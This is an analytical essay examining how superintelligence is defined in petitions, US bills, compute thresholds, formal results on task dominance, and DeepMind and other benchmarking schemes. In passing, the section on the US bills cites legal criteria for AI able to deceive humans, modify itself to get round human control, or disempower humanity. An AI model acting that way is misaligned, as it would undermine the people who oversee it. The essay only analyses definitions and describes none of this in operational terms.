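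The call itself doesn't define superintelligence. The Statement comes closest in an introductory paragraph, which describes leading companies' goal as superintelligence that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), instead defines it as AI capable of "outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". A system that narrowly beat everyone at 501 out of 1,000 tasks would meet the press release's definition. It would fall hundreds of tasks short of the Statement's, and even on those 501 it wouldn't outperform humans "significantly".

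"All humans" is also ambiguous, since it could mean each person separately or everyone working together. In the same press release, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a signatory, expects that AI could surpass "most individuals across most cognitive tasks" within a few years. This standard is weaker still, because it requires AI to outperform only most people, and only on most tasks.

Such loose wording does little harm in a petition. The signatories, who range from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, can agree that nobody should yet build something far beyond human ability without agreeing on exactly where "far beyond" begins. Loose wording also does little harm in a strategy paper. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks" to introduce a discussion of national security, and no legal penalty depends on what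 "nearly" means.

### Bills in the United States Congress

Lawmakers have less freedom. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal put before the U.S. Congress the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Under the bill, an AI is an artificial superintelligence only if it has all three of these characteristics, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

- It can enable a device or software to operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
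- It can enable a device or software to "match or exceed" people's cognitive abilities across "most domains or tasks".
- It can potentially enable a device or software to change its own functions in ways that could plausibly get round human control.

Under the bill's clause about easy modification, a superb predictor could count if a few lines of code would turn it into an agent. The prediction-and-steering definition does not settle this case.

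The comparison with people is much less clear. "Match" requires no margin, and "human" could mean an average adult or a world champion. The "or" in "domains or tasks" also leaves open which to count. Suppose an official lists ten domains, nine with ten tasks each and a tenth, medicine, with 110. A system that beats people at every medical task and nothing else wins at 110 of 200 tasks but in only one of ten domains, so it passes only if the official counts tasks.

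To apply this definition, an official would have to choose the tasks and the people, give the people and the system comparable time and tools, and decide how many wins make "most". Hawley and Blumenthal mostly avoid this difficulty by basing the legal duties on training compute. Developers who train a system with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations must join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and provide information about the system on request. Violations cost at least $1 million a day. The definition of superintelligence mainly guides the programme's research and its advice to Congress.

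The definition matters much more in the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, because the bill would ban superintelligence outright, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. The definition in their summary from early that month, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, this could include products already on sale, since current models match people at many kinds of work.

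The sponsors appear to have narrowed the definition by the time they introduced the bill. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it now covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes AI that exceeds human cognition "across domains", while Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, mentions only a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. Readers of these reports could form quite different ideas of what the bill would ban. Roll Call also reports that President Trump proposed in the same week calling AI in general "superintelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake.

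The Sanders–Casar bill also has a second, independent test, which covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A system doesn't have to surpass humans at "all" tasks, or even "most", to meet this test. It could do so through exceptional skill at hacking and biology while being a mediocre lawyer. The test comes closer to what the sponsors fear, but officials can't run it directly. The bill therefore also bans systems with certain "precursor characteristics", which, Roll Call reports, include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify their own functions. Officials can test for these, though deceiving humans is a low bar unless the rules specify how well a system must do it.

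### Computing power as a substitute

The Sanders–Casar bill also uses a computing-power threshold. It would pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had set rules, and Stan reports that the official summary defines advanced AI as systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations. That is a tenth of the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold. Such a threshold is attractive because officials can check it from records of how many chips were used and for how long. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach 10²⁵ in about twelve days and 10²⁶ in about four months.

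But an official can't tell from computing power which tasks a system can do, whom it can beat or by how much. A very large model trained only to forecast weather would exceed the threshold, while a more capable general system trained by a more efficient method might stay below it. Good jokingly used a similar proxy, neuron count, when he noted a report that one whale had about three times as many neurons as a human and suggested that some whales might be ultraintelligent. Hawley and Blumenthal recognise the problem. They ask for oversight plans that allow for improvements in algorithmic efficiency, and they let the Secretary of Energy propose a new threshold, which Congress would have to approve.

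Officials can reasonably use the substitute as a filter to decide which systems to examine closely, as long as they don't treat a large training run as proof of superintelligence or a small one as proof of safety.

OpenAI and Microsoft have also moved away from a verbal threshold. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) describes how they agreed that some of Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until OpenAI achieved AGI. In October 2025 they announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any such declaration. In April 2026 they made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones. They didn't explain why, so the case doesn't prove that the threshold was unworkable, but it shows two companies with a great deal of money at stake making the threshold matter much less.

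### Could anyone rule on a claim?

Aguilera Briones also asks how well different kinds of AGI definition would let independent judges decide whether a system qualifies. He rates each kind low, partial or high on five criteria: whether it supplies a test, requires breadth, makes clear if the system must act autonomously, specifies the standard of comparison, and keeps a stable meaning over time.

Among definitions that propose a measurement, "AI that matches or exceeds human performance across most cognitive tasks" scores worst. It gets a partial mark for supplying a test and low marks for everything else, because whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks and the people it is compared with after seeing the results. Definitions based on a fixed set of human cognitive tests, with a well-educated adult as the standard, get high marks for the test, the breadth and the comparison. Definitions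 based on how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks also get high marks on these three criteria, but no kind of definition gets top marks on every criterion.

He then considers the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The evidence he uses, from 2024 and 2025, could support that claim only under the loosest kind of definition. The cognitive tests also compare systems with a well-educated adult, but they require a system to match that person across the whole range of abilities, and the systems had serious weaknesses in long-term memory. So specifying the human used for comparison isn't enough to settle a dispute if the tasks are left unspecified.

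The scores don't apply directly to the bills, since Aguilera Briones excludes legal thresholds and definitions of superintelligence. He also chose the definitions and scored them all himself, so another judge might score them differently. But the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's comparison with humans matches the loosest kind of definition almost word for word, and the complaint about unspecified tasks and people clearly applies to the bill too. The bill would probably score higher on autonomy, which it explicitly requires, although "long stretches of time" could mean a day or a year.

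Fixing the tasks in advance would make a law easier to apply, but it would also change what the law covers. A system could far surpass people on every listed test and still fail at something nobody thought to include. An open-ended "essentially all" would be harder to apply, because an official could never finish testing for it. A company could also defend itself by producing a handful of tasks at which its system loses to people, and this defense becomes easier the more closely a ban follows Good's "all".

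That might push lawmakers towards "most" or "a broad range". Aguilera Briones notes that false alarms can reasonably be accepted in a rule meant to trigger protection early, but not in a rule for settling disputes. This is a fair argument for a loose threshold for inspections or a temporary pause, but a poor one when crossing the threshold can send people to prison, because people need to know beforehand what the law forbids.

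The main wordings compare as follows:

| Source | Which tasks | Which humans | What margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | "all the intellectual activities" | "any man however clever" | "far surpass" |
| Bostrom, first definition | "virtually all domains of interest" | "humans" | "greatly exceeds" |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | "almost every" prediction and steering problem with room to improve | "any human" | "much more capable" |
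| Future of Life Institute, Statement | "essentially all cognitive tasks" | "all humans" | "significantly outperform" |
| Hardin, press release | "most cognitive tasks" | "all humans" | any |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | "nearly all cognitive tasks" | "humans" | "vastly better" |
| U.S. Congress, Hawley–Blumenthal bill | "most domains or tasks" | "human", unspecified | none: "match or exceed" |
| Sanders and Casar, early summary | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "human", unspecified | none: "match or exceed" |
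| Sanders–Casar bill, as Stan reports it | most domains or tasks | human, unspecified | any |

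## Tic-tac-toe, uncertain forecasts and the strict reading of "all tasks"

Good's ultraintelligent machine must far surpass people at every intellectual activity. *The Problem*, a recent essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is just as strict, describing artificial superintelligence as AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities". No AI could meet that description if it is read literally.

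Read strictly, "all tasks" includes some at which no machine can surpass humans. In tic-tac-toe, the best any machine can do against a careful adult is draw every game. Nor can a machine beat a person at adding two and three if the scoring rule ignores speed.

These ties rule out surpassing people at every task, but they don't rule out dominance, which only requires a machine to do at least as well as people at every task and better at one or more. It is also impossible, for a less obvious reason, to satisfy a strict reading that could instead require only that nobody ever does better than the machine at any task.

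### Forecasts that lose to luck

Suppose forecaster A gives rain an 80 percent chance tomorrow and forecaster B gives it 70 percent. If it rains, A has the better log score, −0.22 against −0.36. If it stays dry, B has the better score, −1.20 against −1.61, and B would also score better under any other strictly proper rule. Even if A is perfectly calibrated, so that it rains on exactly 80 percent of the days when A gives that chance, B still beats A on the one such day in five that stays dry.

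If each day's forecast counts as a separate task, A loses a fifth of these tasks without making any mistake. A does even worse when compared with everyone alive. If 1,024 people each guess ten tosses of a fair coin, on average one of them will get all ten right. A machine that gives heads a 50 percent chance each time will score below that person, and better reasoning would not help.

We could reduce the role of luck by making the task a long series of forecasts. Over 100 such days, if the weather on each is independent of the rest, B finishes ahead only if it rains on 75 days or fewer, which has about a 13 percent chance. Over 1,000 days, B's chance falls to about one in ten thousand. We could also ignore luck and compare expected scores, in which case A always wins, with −0.50 against B's −0.53. This is a sensible way to compare forecasters, but then even a claim about "every task" relies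 on an average within each task.

### Why no policy wins everywhere

The strict reading fails even when performance is measured by expected score, because some tasks reliably reward what would usually be a mistake. If a history exam is marked from a faulty answer key, a student who shares the examiner's error will get a higher mark than an otherwise identical student who knows the correct answer.

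*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves a general version of this. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does after each possible history of actions and observations. If a person and a machine have policies that behave differently, there is a first history after which they choose different actions. Suppose the person then opens the left door and the machine opens the right.

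One possible environment brings the person and the machine to the doors by the same route. From then on, it gives one point at every step to whoever opened the left door and nothing to whoever opened the right. The person opens the left door and the machine opens the right, so the person does better there. In a second environment with the rewards swapped, the machine does better. Neither policy dominates the other, regardless of how clever either one is.

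The arithmetic is short. Let γₜ be the weight that the agent gives to a reward at step t, and let the policies part at step k. Both collect the same rewards before that, so the person's lead in the first environment is

γₖ + γₖ₊₁ + γₖ₊₂ + …

This sum is positive as long as the agent still cares about any reward from step k onwards.

The proof still holds if we restrict the comparison to simple environments. The environment with the doors only has to store one finite history and one winning action, so a very basic computer could run it, even if no computer could run the policies. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves the same result for a narrower class of environments.

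Every policy, even that of never doing anything, is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, is Pareto optimal. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* presents this as a necessary condition for an optimal agent, but every agent meets it. The same work explains that a policy tailored to one environment will outdo a general agent there and will probably do worse elsewhere. AIXI is optimal only on average over all computable tasks, with the simpler ones weighted more.

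*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2018) proves a matching result about prediction. For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a sequence of zeros and ones that it gets wrong at every step. To build the sequence, we run the predictor to get its next guess, write down the opposite, and repeat. Suppose a predictor first guesses 0, then always predicts that the last digit will repeat. The sequence it always gets wrong is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which a child who expects the digits to alternate would get right.

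A more sophisticated predictor has the same problem, because the sequence that defeats it is never much more complex than the predictor itself. Letting the predictor guess at random doesn't help either, since we can always write down the digit it is less likely to choose, and it will then do no better than a coin flip.

"All tasks" includes these tasks even though they are contrived. Nobody chooses a doctor or an engineer by how well they would do in a world designed to punish their next decision, but anyone who wants to exclude such tasks has to explain which tasks are natural enough to count. The faulty answer key also shows that some awkward cases are not mathematical constructions.

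Other tasks are defined in a way that favours a particular person. If Maria thinks of a digit and is then asked to name it, she gets it right every time, while a machine with no access to her thoughts can do no better than give each digit a 10 percent chance. Greater intelligence won't let the machine match her, although a good enough brain scanner might.

It seems fair to exclude such tasks by requiring that both sides have the same information. That requirement is harder to apply to ordinary work. A manager's predictions about who will resign are based partly on ten years of watching her staff, and a machine's predictions about a drug's side effects are based partly on having read every paper on the subject. Excluding everything that only one side knows would exclude much of what we normally count as ability.

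### Superhuman or else optimal

The simplest repair deals with tic-tac-toe. Instead of requiring a machine to be far better than people in every cognitive domain, we can require it to be either far better or perfect. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* sets out a scale that includes both levels, using board games for most of its examples:

| Level | What it means | Example |
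|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | Can do nothing that people can't | Chess in 1966, against a master |
| Infrahuman | Clearly weaker, with some surprising moves | Chess in 1986, against a master |
| Par-human | Wins some and loses some | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | As good as exceptional people | Chess just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess in 2006 |
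| Efficient | Human advice adds nothing | Chess in about 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | Far better, or wins in ways that experts don't understand | Speed of arithmetic; the first signs in Go in 2017 |
| Optimal | Nothing could do better | Draughts in 2007 |

The levels don't always come in this order. Perfect play at tic-tac-toe is optimal but not superhuman, because people can play perfectly too. A system can also be strongly superhuman without being efficient. Some Go programs, for example, shock masters with their play but have weaknesses the masters can see.

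"Strongly superhuman or else optimal" works for tic-tac-toe, but it can exclude a machine that beats everyone in a domain where people are nearly perfect. Suppose the best human speller gets 995 words right out of 1,000 and a machine gets 998. The machine fails the test in spelling because it is neither perfect nor far ahead of the best human. We could instead measure how much of the gap between the best human score and a perfect score the machine closes, which here is (998 − 995)/(1,000 − 995), or 60 percent.

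Either version requires us to know what perfection is. Researchers have worked out perfect play for draughts but not for chess, so nobody can certify that a chess program is optimal, however rarely it loses. It isn't clear what would count as proof that someone had run a company perfectly.

The repair also depends on treating a domain as a unit. A machine can't be optimal in each of the two environments with the doors, but it can be optimal across them together by opening the door that is more likely to give a reward. Identifying that door requires knowing how often each environment comes up, so we still need the weights that dominance was supposed to avoid, now within the domain.

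### Errors that people could catch in advance

Another way to fix the definition is to stop comparing scores. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent efficient relative to you, within a domain, if it never makes a real error there that you can systematically predict. For prediction, this means you can't tell in advance which way its estimates are biased. For steering, it means the agent's strategy satisfies its preferences at least as well as the best strategy you can think of.

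The stock market is the model for this. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, from If Anyone Builds It, imagines an uncle who buys Nintendo shares at $14.81 because he likes the Super Mario games. The people selling to him have heard of Super Mario too, so the price already reflects the games' popularity. The price may still prove badly wrong, but hardly anyone can say beforehand whether it is too high or too low.

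Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same idea to estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. Aliens with far better science wouldn't get the number exactly right. But we shouldn't expect them to forget how light hydrogen is and guess 10 percent too low, since anything that occurs to us would also occur to them.

This standard handles most of the hard cases well. A perfect tic-tac-toe player makes no errors. If it stays dry and B's forecast beats A's, B was lucky, and nobody could have used B's forecasts to correct A's. A machine that opens the wrong door hasn't made a predictable error unless the person had some reason to expect the prize behind the other one. Maria can still predict that the machine will give too low a probability to the digit she has in mind. But the market comparison already excludes such cases, because the claim is only that people can't reliably beat prices using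 public information.

The comparison is weaker for steering. Prices don't choose between plans, and according to Arbital, nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on a market that would design a nuclear plant no engineer could improve. Companies do choose between plans, but investors often spot their mistakes. For example, a share price may jump when a company dismisses a chief executive whom investors had considered a liability for years. According to Arbital, no known agent is efficient at steering outside very limited domains.

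Even chess is a doubtful case. Arbital's scale puts chess programs at about the efficient level in 2016, because teams of humans and computers had begun to lose to computers alone. Its article on efficiency says that a strong human player might still find a better move than the program's. Both could be right, because a grandmaster's advice may improve a few moves but spoil others, and so be worthless on average. The program would then count as efficient if the grandmaster couldn't tell the good advice from the bad during the game.

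Efficiency differs from superiority, since two identical forecasters with the same information are efficient relative to each other though neither is better. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that in practice a large gap in skill usually produces efficiency. Someone slightly better than you at chess will still make blunders that you can recognize. But when Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, makes a move that looks bad, you assume you have missed something. Carlsen still isn't efficient relative to Stockfish, because efficiency always depends on who is looking for the errors.

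A commenter on Arbital's article doubts that the threshold matters much, because nothing important about safety or economic value seems to change when a machine becomes smarter than people in every way. The commenter adds that most arguments about superintelligence require only a machine that is smarter in some ways. The person who replied concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion requires, but defends the idea as a short answer to people who predict that a very capable AI will do something foolish that they themselves would have avoided. That is a good use for it, though it makes efficiency a rule for reasoning about superintelligence more than a definition of it.

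Another commenter offers a proof that any superintelligence must be efficient. If people could predict an error in one of its estimates, the superintelligence could predict it too, because predicting the error is a task and a superintelligence is by definition better than people at every task. It would then have corrected the error. But if the definition allows exceptions, a superintelligence might not be better than people at predicting its own errors. The proof therefore relies on the strict reading of "every task", which nothing can satisfy.

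### Headroom

Yudkowsky and Soares's exemption for tasks with little headroom covers tic-tac-toe and also the door environments as Leike and Hutter construct them. A person who opens the left door earns the maximum from then on, so no headroom remains.

The problem returns if we add a third door that gives one point at every step but that nobody thinks of trying, and cut the reward for the left door to half a point. People then get half the possible points, which leaves plenty of headroom, and the machine that opens the right door still gets none. So a definition limited to tasks with headroom can't require success at all of them either.

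In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson give two reasons why headroom may be small. A task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, or so hard that even an unlimited intellect could do little better than we can. Many of their examples of hard tasks involve chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. They estimate that existing detailed weather simulations are useful for about ten days ahead, after which historical averages give better forecasts. Better simulations may extend that limit somewhat, but each extra day requires much more precise information about the atmosphere.

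*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) works through a simpler case. Each time the ball hits a round bumper, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After twelve bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, so an error the size of an atom becomes a couple of centimetres, about the size of a bumper. A measurement a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only four bounces. Even that precision isn't available at this scale, because by Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, measuring the ball's position more precisely would make its speed less certain.

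How much room a chaotic system leaves for better prediction depends on the question. AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger's work, notes that the overall statistics of chaotic motion are often predictable when the details aren't. Nobody will ever forecast whether it rains in Lisbon on a particular afternoon three years from now much better than the historical average does, but a better climate model might help predict the number of wet days that year. Heninger and Johnson add that in some systems the statistics themselves shift unpredictably, so forecasting them instead of the details doesn't always work.

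Missing information limits how far a superintelligence can surpass humans, even without chaos. If a fair coin lies under a cup, a person who gives heads a 50 percent chance is already making the best possible forecast, and a superintelligence that can't see the coin could only match it. Computation also sets limits. Finding the shortest route through thousands of cities may take an impractical amount of time in the worst case, however clever the planner. Genewein and colleagues list this kind of computational difficulty among the fundamental limits on any superintelligence, together with the speed of light, the energy that computation needs, the time that experiments take and questions that no program can answer. They add that approximate solutions often work well in practice.

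They also concede that limits like these rarely settle whether a particular achievement, such as curing ageing, is possible. This is a problem for the definition, because measuring headroom requires knowing the best possible performance, which people are bad at estimating. Go players measure differences in strength by how many extra stones the weaker player needs at the start. Arbital quotes the view that top players had thought they were one or two stones short of perfect play, and revised this to three or four after they encountered AlphaGo. Before then, anyone who relied on expert opinion would have greatly underestimated the headroom in Go.

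### Steering what nobody can predict

One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post objects that chaotic systems can also be steered. If a tiny change in the ball's path makes a huge difference later, then a tiny push at the right moment can send the ball almost anywhere. A weak but clever agent might therefore control a chaotic system that a strong but stupid one couldn't.

It is hard to know which push to give. Another commenter replies that anyone who knew the system's state precisely enough to choose the push could also have predicted what the system would do, and that an agent can't control more than it can predict. The objector answers that steering needs less precision if the agent can keep intervening. If a player could locate the ball to within a millimetre after every bounce and nudge it back on course, the error would grow only to about five millimetres before the next correction.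 Without corrections, it would reach 12 centimetres after three bounces and soon exceed the size of the machine.

This seems right, subject to a third commenter's condition. Once the agent loses contact with the system, the system stops doing what the agent wanted. Other agents may also resist, and they can undo a subtle intervention with much cruder ones if they react quickly enough.

People usually deal with chaos by avoiding it. A good pinball player tries to keep the ball away from the bumpers and near the flippers, where it is easier to control. We build roofs instead of waiting for a perfect weather forecast. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out that if chaos made planning hopeless for a superintelligence, it would also be hopeless for humans, yet humans manage to plan a good deal. So a domain can have very little headroom for prediction and plenty for steering, and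 an examiner has to estimate the two separately.

### Counting the exceptions

Since no machine can win every task, even among those with headroom, a usable definition has to allow exceptions. Yudkowsky and Soares's "almost every" does so without giving a number. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, tries to supply the number. He sorts a fixed collection of tasks into families, such as coding or web browsing, and compares a system with teams of human experts, or with the best existing automated systems, under the same constraints. For each family he calculates a margin:

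m = (system's average score − experts' average score) / standard error of the difference.

The system wins a family if m is at least some threshold, which Chojecki suggests setting at 2. To count as a superintelligence, it must win at least 95 percent of the families. But the same condition also requires it to reach the threshold in every family, so the proposal requires success in all the families on its list rather than almost all. Chojecki acknowledges that this makes the coverage 100 percent and says he keeps the 95 percent figure as a reminder.

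That version fails on tic-tac-toe. If the system and the experts both play perfectly, the difference between their scores and its standard error are both zero, so the margin is undefined. A single family of easy tasks would stop any system from qualifying.

The margin m also depends on the number of tasks in a family, because the standard error shrinks as the family gets larger. It is a reasonable measure of how confident we can be that a system is better than the experts, but it shows little about whether the system is far better. Suppose a system averages one point more than the experts on a scale of 100, and the gap varies from task to task with a standard deviation of ten points. With 25 tasks in the family, m is 0.5 and the system fails, but with 400 tasks, m is 2 and the system passes with the same one-point lead. In a family of five tasks, the smallest size Chojecki allows, a system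 that leads by 30 points can fail if its results vary enough.

Chojecki adds other conditions, including that the system keeps integrating new tools and successfully revising itself. A machine that outperformed everyone at every task but had stopped improving would therefore not qualify as superintelligent.

If we drop the demand for every family and keep the 95 percent rule, we have to decide what counts as one family. Chojecki's formula gives each family equal weight, however large or important it is. The table shows what happens when an examiner splits one family into several and the system's results stay the same:

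| Case | Families won | Families in total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X, original list | 95 | 100 | 95% |
| System X, after splitting one lost family into 10 | 95 | 109 | 87% |
| System Y, original list | 80 | 100 | 80% |
| System Y, after splitting one won family into 301 | 380 | 400 | 95% |

System X stops being a superintelligence because the examiner divided one skill it lacks into ten, and System Y becomes one because the examiner listed 301 board games instead of writing "board games". In general, if a system wins w families out of n, splitting a lost family into k parts changes its coverage to w/(n + k − 1), and splitting a won family changes it to (w + k − 1)/(n + k − 1). If the system has won at least one family and lost at least one, an examiner can bring its coverage as close to zero or 100 percent as they like by making k large enough.

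Fixing the list before the test, as Chojecki does, doesn't show that the list was a good one. If the list is meant to cover every possible task, it is infinite, and a percentage is undefined until someone puts the tasks in order. Suppose a system wins infinitely many tasks and loses infinitely many. If we alternate wins and losses, it wins half. We can also list the same tasks with two wins for every loss, since neither kind runs out, and then it wins two thirds.

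Weighting tasks by importance would make the count less arbitrary, since splitting a family of tasks would also split its weight. Someone would still have to choose the weights, but their choice matters least for a system that rarely loses under any sensible division of the tasks. Such a system could still lose to Maria at naming her own digit, or to a student whose mistakes match the answer key, but those losses would make few people hesitate to call it superintelligent.

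## Google DeepMind's 2026 definition: which humans must be surpassed

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology available in 2010. They compare such a group to a whole specialised research field or a large corporation.

In ten years, a group of 20,000 experts would put in 200,000 years of work, or about 5,000 forty-year careers. The machine has to beat such a group at virtually every task people care about, with separate experts and a separate ten years for each task.

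Genewein and colleagues set a far lower bar for AGI, which only has to match the median person on most cognitive tasks. A system that was as good as an expert at everything, but no better, would fall between the two definitions. They accept that it would arguably be a kind of superintelligence too, since nobody is an expert at everything. They don't try to draw sharper lines, because they think of intelligence as a continuum. As an informal guide, they use universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's average of performance over all computable tasks.

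### Why the date is 2010

People become more capable as their tools improve, so a machine can lose its lead over them without getting any worse. Before AlphaFold, finding the shape of one protein could take months or years of laboratory work. Biologists can now run AlphaFold themselves, so if people may use every current tool, AlphaFold no longer outperforms them. Fixing the technology at 2010 keeps the standard constant. It also addresses the extreme case in which people match a superintelligence by building one, because Genewein and colleagues judge that a group of this size couldn't build one in ten years starting with 2010 technology.

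The date limits only the tools the group starts with. AlphaFold's breakthrough version appeared in 2020, so tens of thousands of experts who set out in 2010 to predict protein shapes might have built something like it before their time ran out. To decide whether AlphaFold beats this baseline, we would have to guess what they would have invented.

The group's knowledge also stops in 2010, since Genewein and colleagues freeze "cultural artifacts" such as textbooks too. Experts from 2010 can't say who won the 2022 World Cup or repair a program in a language that didn't exist yet. A machine would beat them at these tasks just by having newer information. We could give the group recent facts but not recent tools, though a manual for a new programming language contains facts and is also a tool.

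A fixed date is also a poor guide to who would win a real conflict, which is what worries Yudkowsky and Soares. A machine that passed the test might still face people with AI defences. A machine could also fail the test because a research field would do better given ten years, yet still defeat people who have only a week to respond.

A definition could avoid dates by calling a system superintelligent once human help adds nothing to its work. This would extend Arbital's "efficient" level, which chess programs reached in about 2016, to every field. But a system can be efficient without being better than its helpers, like the two identical forecasters, whereas Genewein and colleagues' comparison with a group at least requires the machine to be ahead. Human help can also be useful to a system that is far better. For example, a brilliant medical AI would still do better if patients told it where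 they hurt. The standard would also change with technology, because people with better tools can offer more help.

### From the median person to the best one

An earlier DeepMind scheme, Levels of AGI, compares AI systems only with individuals. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, rank systems by the share of people they outperform. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. A system at the top level, "Superhuman", outperforms 100 percent of humans. One that does this at a single task, as AlphaFold does, is a superhuman narrow AI, while one that does it across a wide range of tasks is a superintelligence. Morris and colleagues decline to say what share of tasks a system must pass, but expect it to be very high, though probably not 100 percent.

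Genewein and colleagues equate their AGI with the "Competent" level, but the two groups use "median" differently. Morris and colleagues take the median only among adults who have the relevant skill. Most people know no Finnish, so a machine with a phrasebook could translate it better than the median human. Matching the median person who speaks Finnish is much harder. The same gap appears in any task that takes years of training, including most of the work that people pay experts to do.

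Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, use a different sample: a representative group of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. They would test ten broad faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and report the percentage of people a system outperforms on each. They note that matching the best person in the sample would be a more demanding standard, but that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

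The maximum also depends on how many people take the test. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 people will typically score about 2.5 standard deviations above average, the best of 10,000 about 3.9 and the best of eight billion about 6.4. So a machine that beats everyone in a large study may still score well below the best person alive. Tournaments identify that person in chess, but there is no known best person for skills such as negotiating rent.

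Any success at a task no human can do beats "100 percent of humans." Morris and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might communicate with animals or decode thoughts from brain signals, and they count such abilities as outperforming everyone. By that reasoning, a radio is superhuman at receiving radio waves. Abilities that humans lack may matter a great deal, but an examiner who lists enough of them can make almost any machine look superhuman.

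### Individuals against groups

Genewein and colleagues chose groups of humans as the comparison partly because it is hard to say what counts as one machine. A single superintelligence might consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so comparing it with one person seems odd. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) also predicts that superintelligence will perform intellectual feats beyond any human "or even collection of humans".

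Large groups aren't always better than their members. A thousand chess players voting on each move might well lose to Magnus Carlsen. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the group's performance as the best that people could achieve, whether through one individual or a team of the ideal size. In symbols, the baseline for task t is

B_N(t) = the highest score on t by any group of at most N people.

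Because a group of one is allowed, B_N(t) can never fall as N grows. At chess, the group can simply let Carlsen play.

The same system can count as superintelligent against one human baseline but not another. The table illustrates this with a hypothetical system that is about as good as a strong specialist in every field. It gives made-up scores out of 100 for the system, a median person, the best individual for each task, a firm with 10,000 staff and a year to work, and a research field with ten years.

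| Task | System | Median person | Best individual | Firm | Research field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a contract from Finnish | 95 | 0 | 92 | 94 | 97 |
| Diagnosing a rare disease | 85 | 2 | 80 | 83 | 90 |
| Forecasting next month's rainfall | 62 | 40 | 58 | 61 | 61 |
| Negotiating a trade treaty | 70 | 20 | 75 | 80 | 85 |
| Designing an airliner | 55 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 90 |
| Tasks the system wins | | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

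The system easily counts as AGI. It beats the best individual at four out of five tasks, which is "most" but hardly "virtually all". It also beats the firm at most tasks, but it beats the research field only at the rainfall forecast, where extra experts barely help. If 10,000 copies working together raised the airliner score to 85, the system would beat the firm at that task but not the field.

A stronger baseline also leaves less room for improvement. Suppose the best proofreader misses five errors in a long book, while ten thousand proofreaders together miss none. A machine could improve on the individual but not on the group. If the group were the standard, Yudkowsky and Soares would exempt the task because no improvement would be possible. Genewein and colleagues' wording has no such exemption, so every task that a large group can do perfectly has to count as one of the exceptions that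 "virtually all" allows.

Nobody could run the full comparison, since it would mean hiring a research field for a decade for each task. Genewein and colleagues concede that their definition would lead to "completely impractical benchmarks", and add that people might not even recognise a superintelligence if they gave it only mundane work. The definition describes a level of ability clearly enough, but checking whether a system has reached it means estimating what the experts would have done.

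### What a fair comparison holds equal

Even much smaller comparisons can pit a well-equipped machine against badly equipped people. In 2025 Microsoft tested a diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that the system diagnosed 85 percent correctly, against 19.9 percent for 21 American and British doctors. The doctors were generalists who had to work alone, without search engines, textbooks or AI, whereas the system, according to Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, emulates a panel of physicians with different approaches. The test therefore doesn't show how the system would compare with a team of specialists who could look things up.

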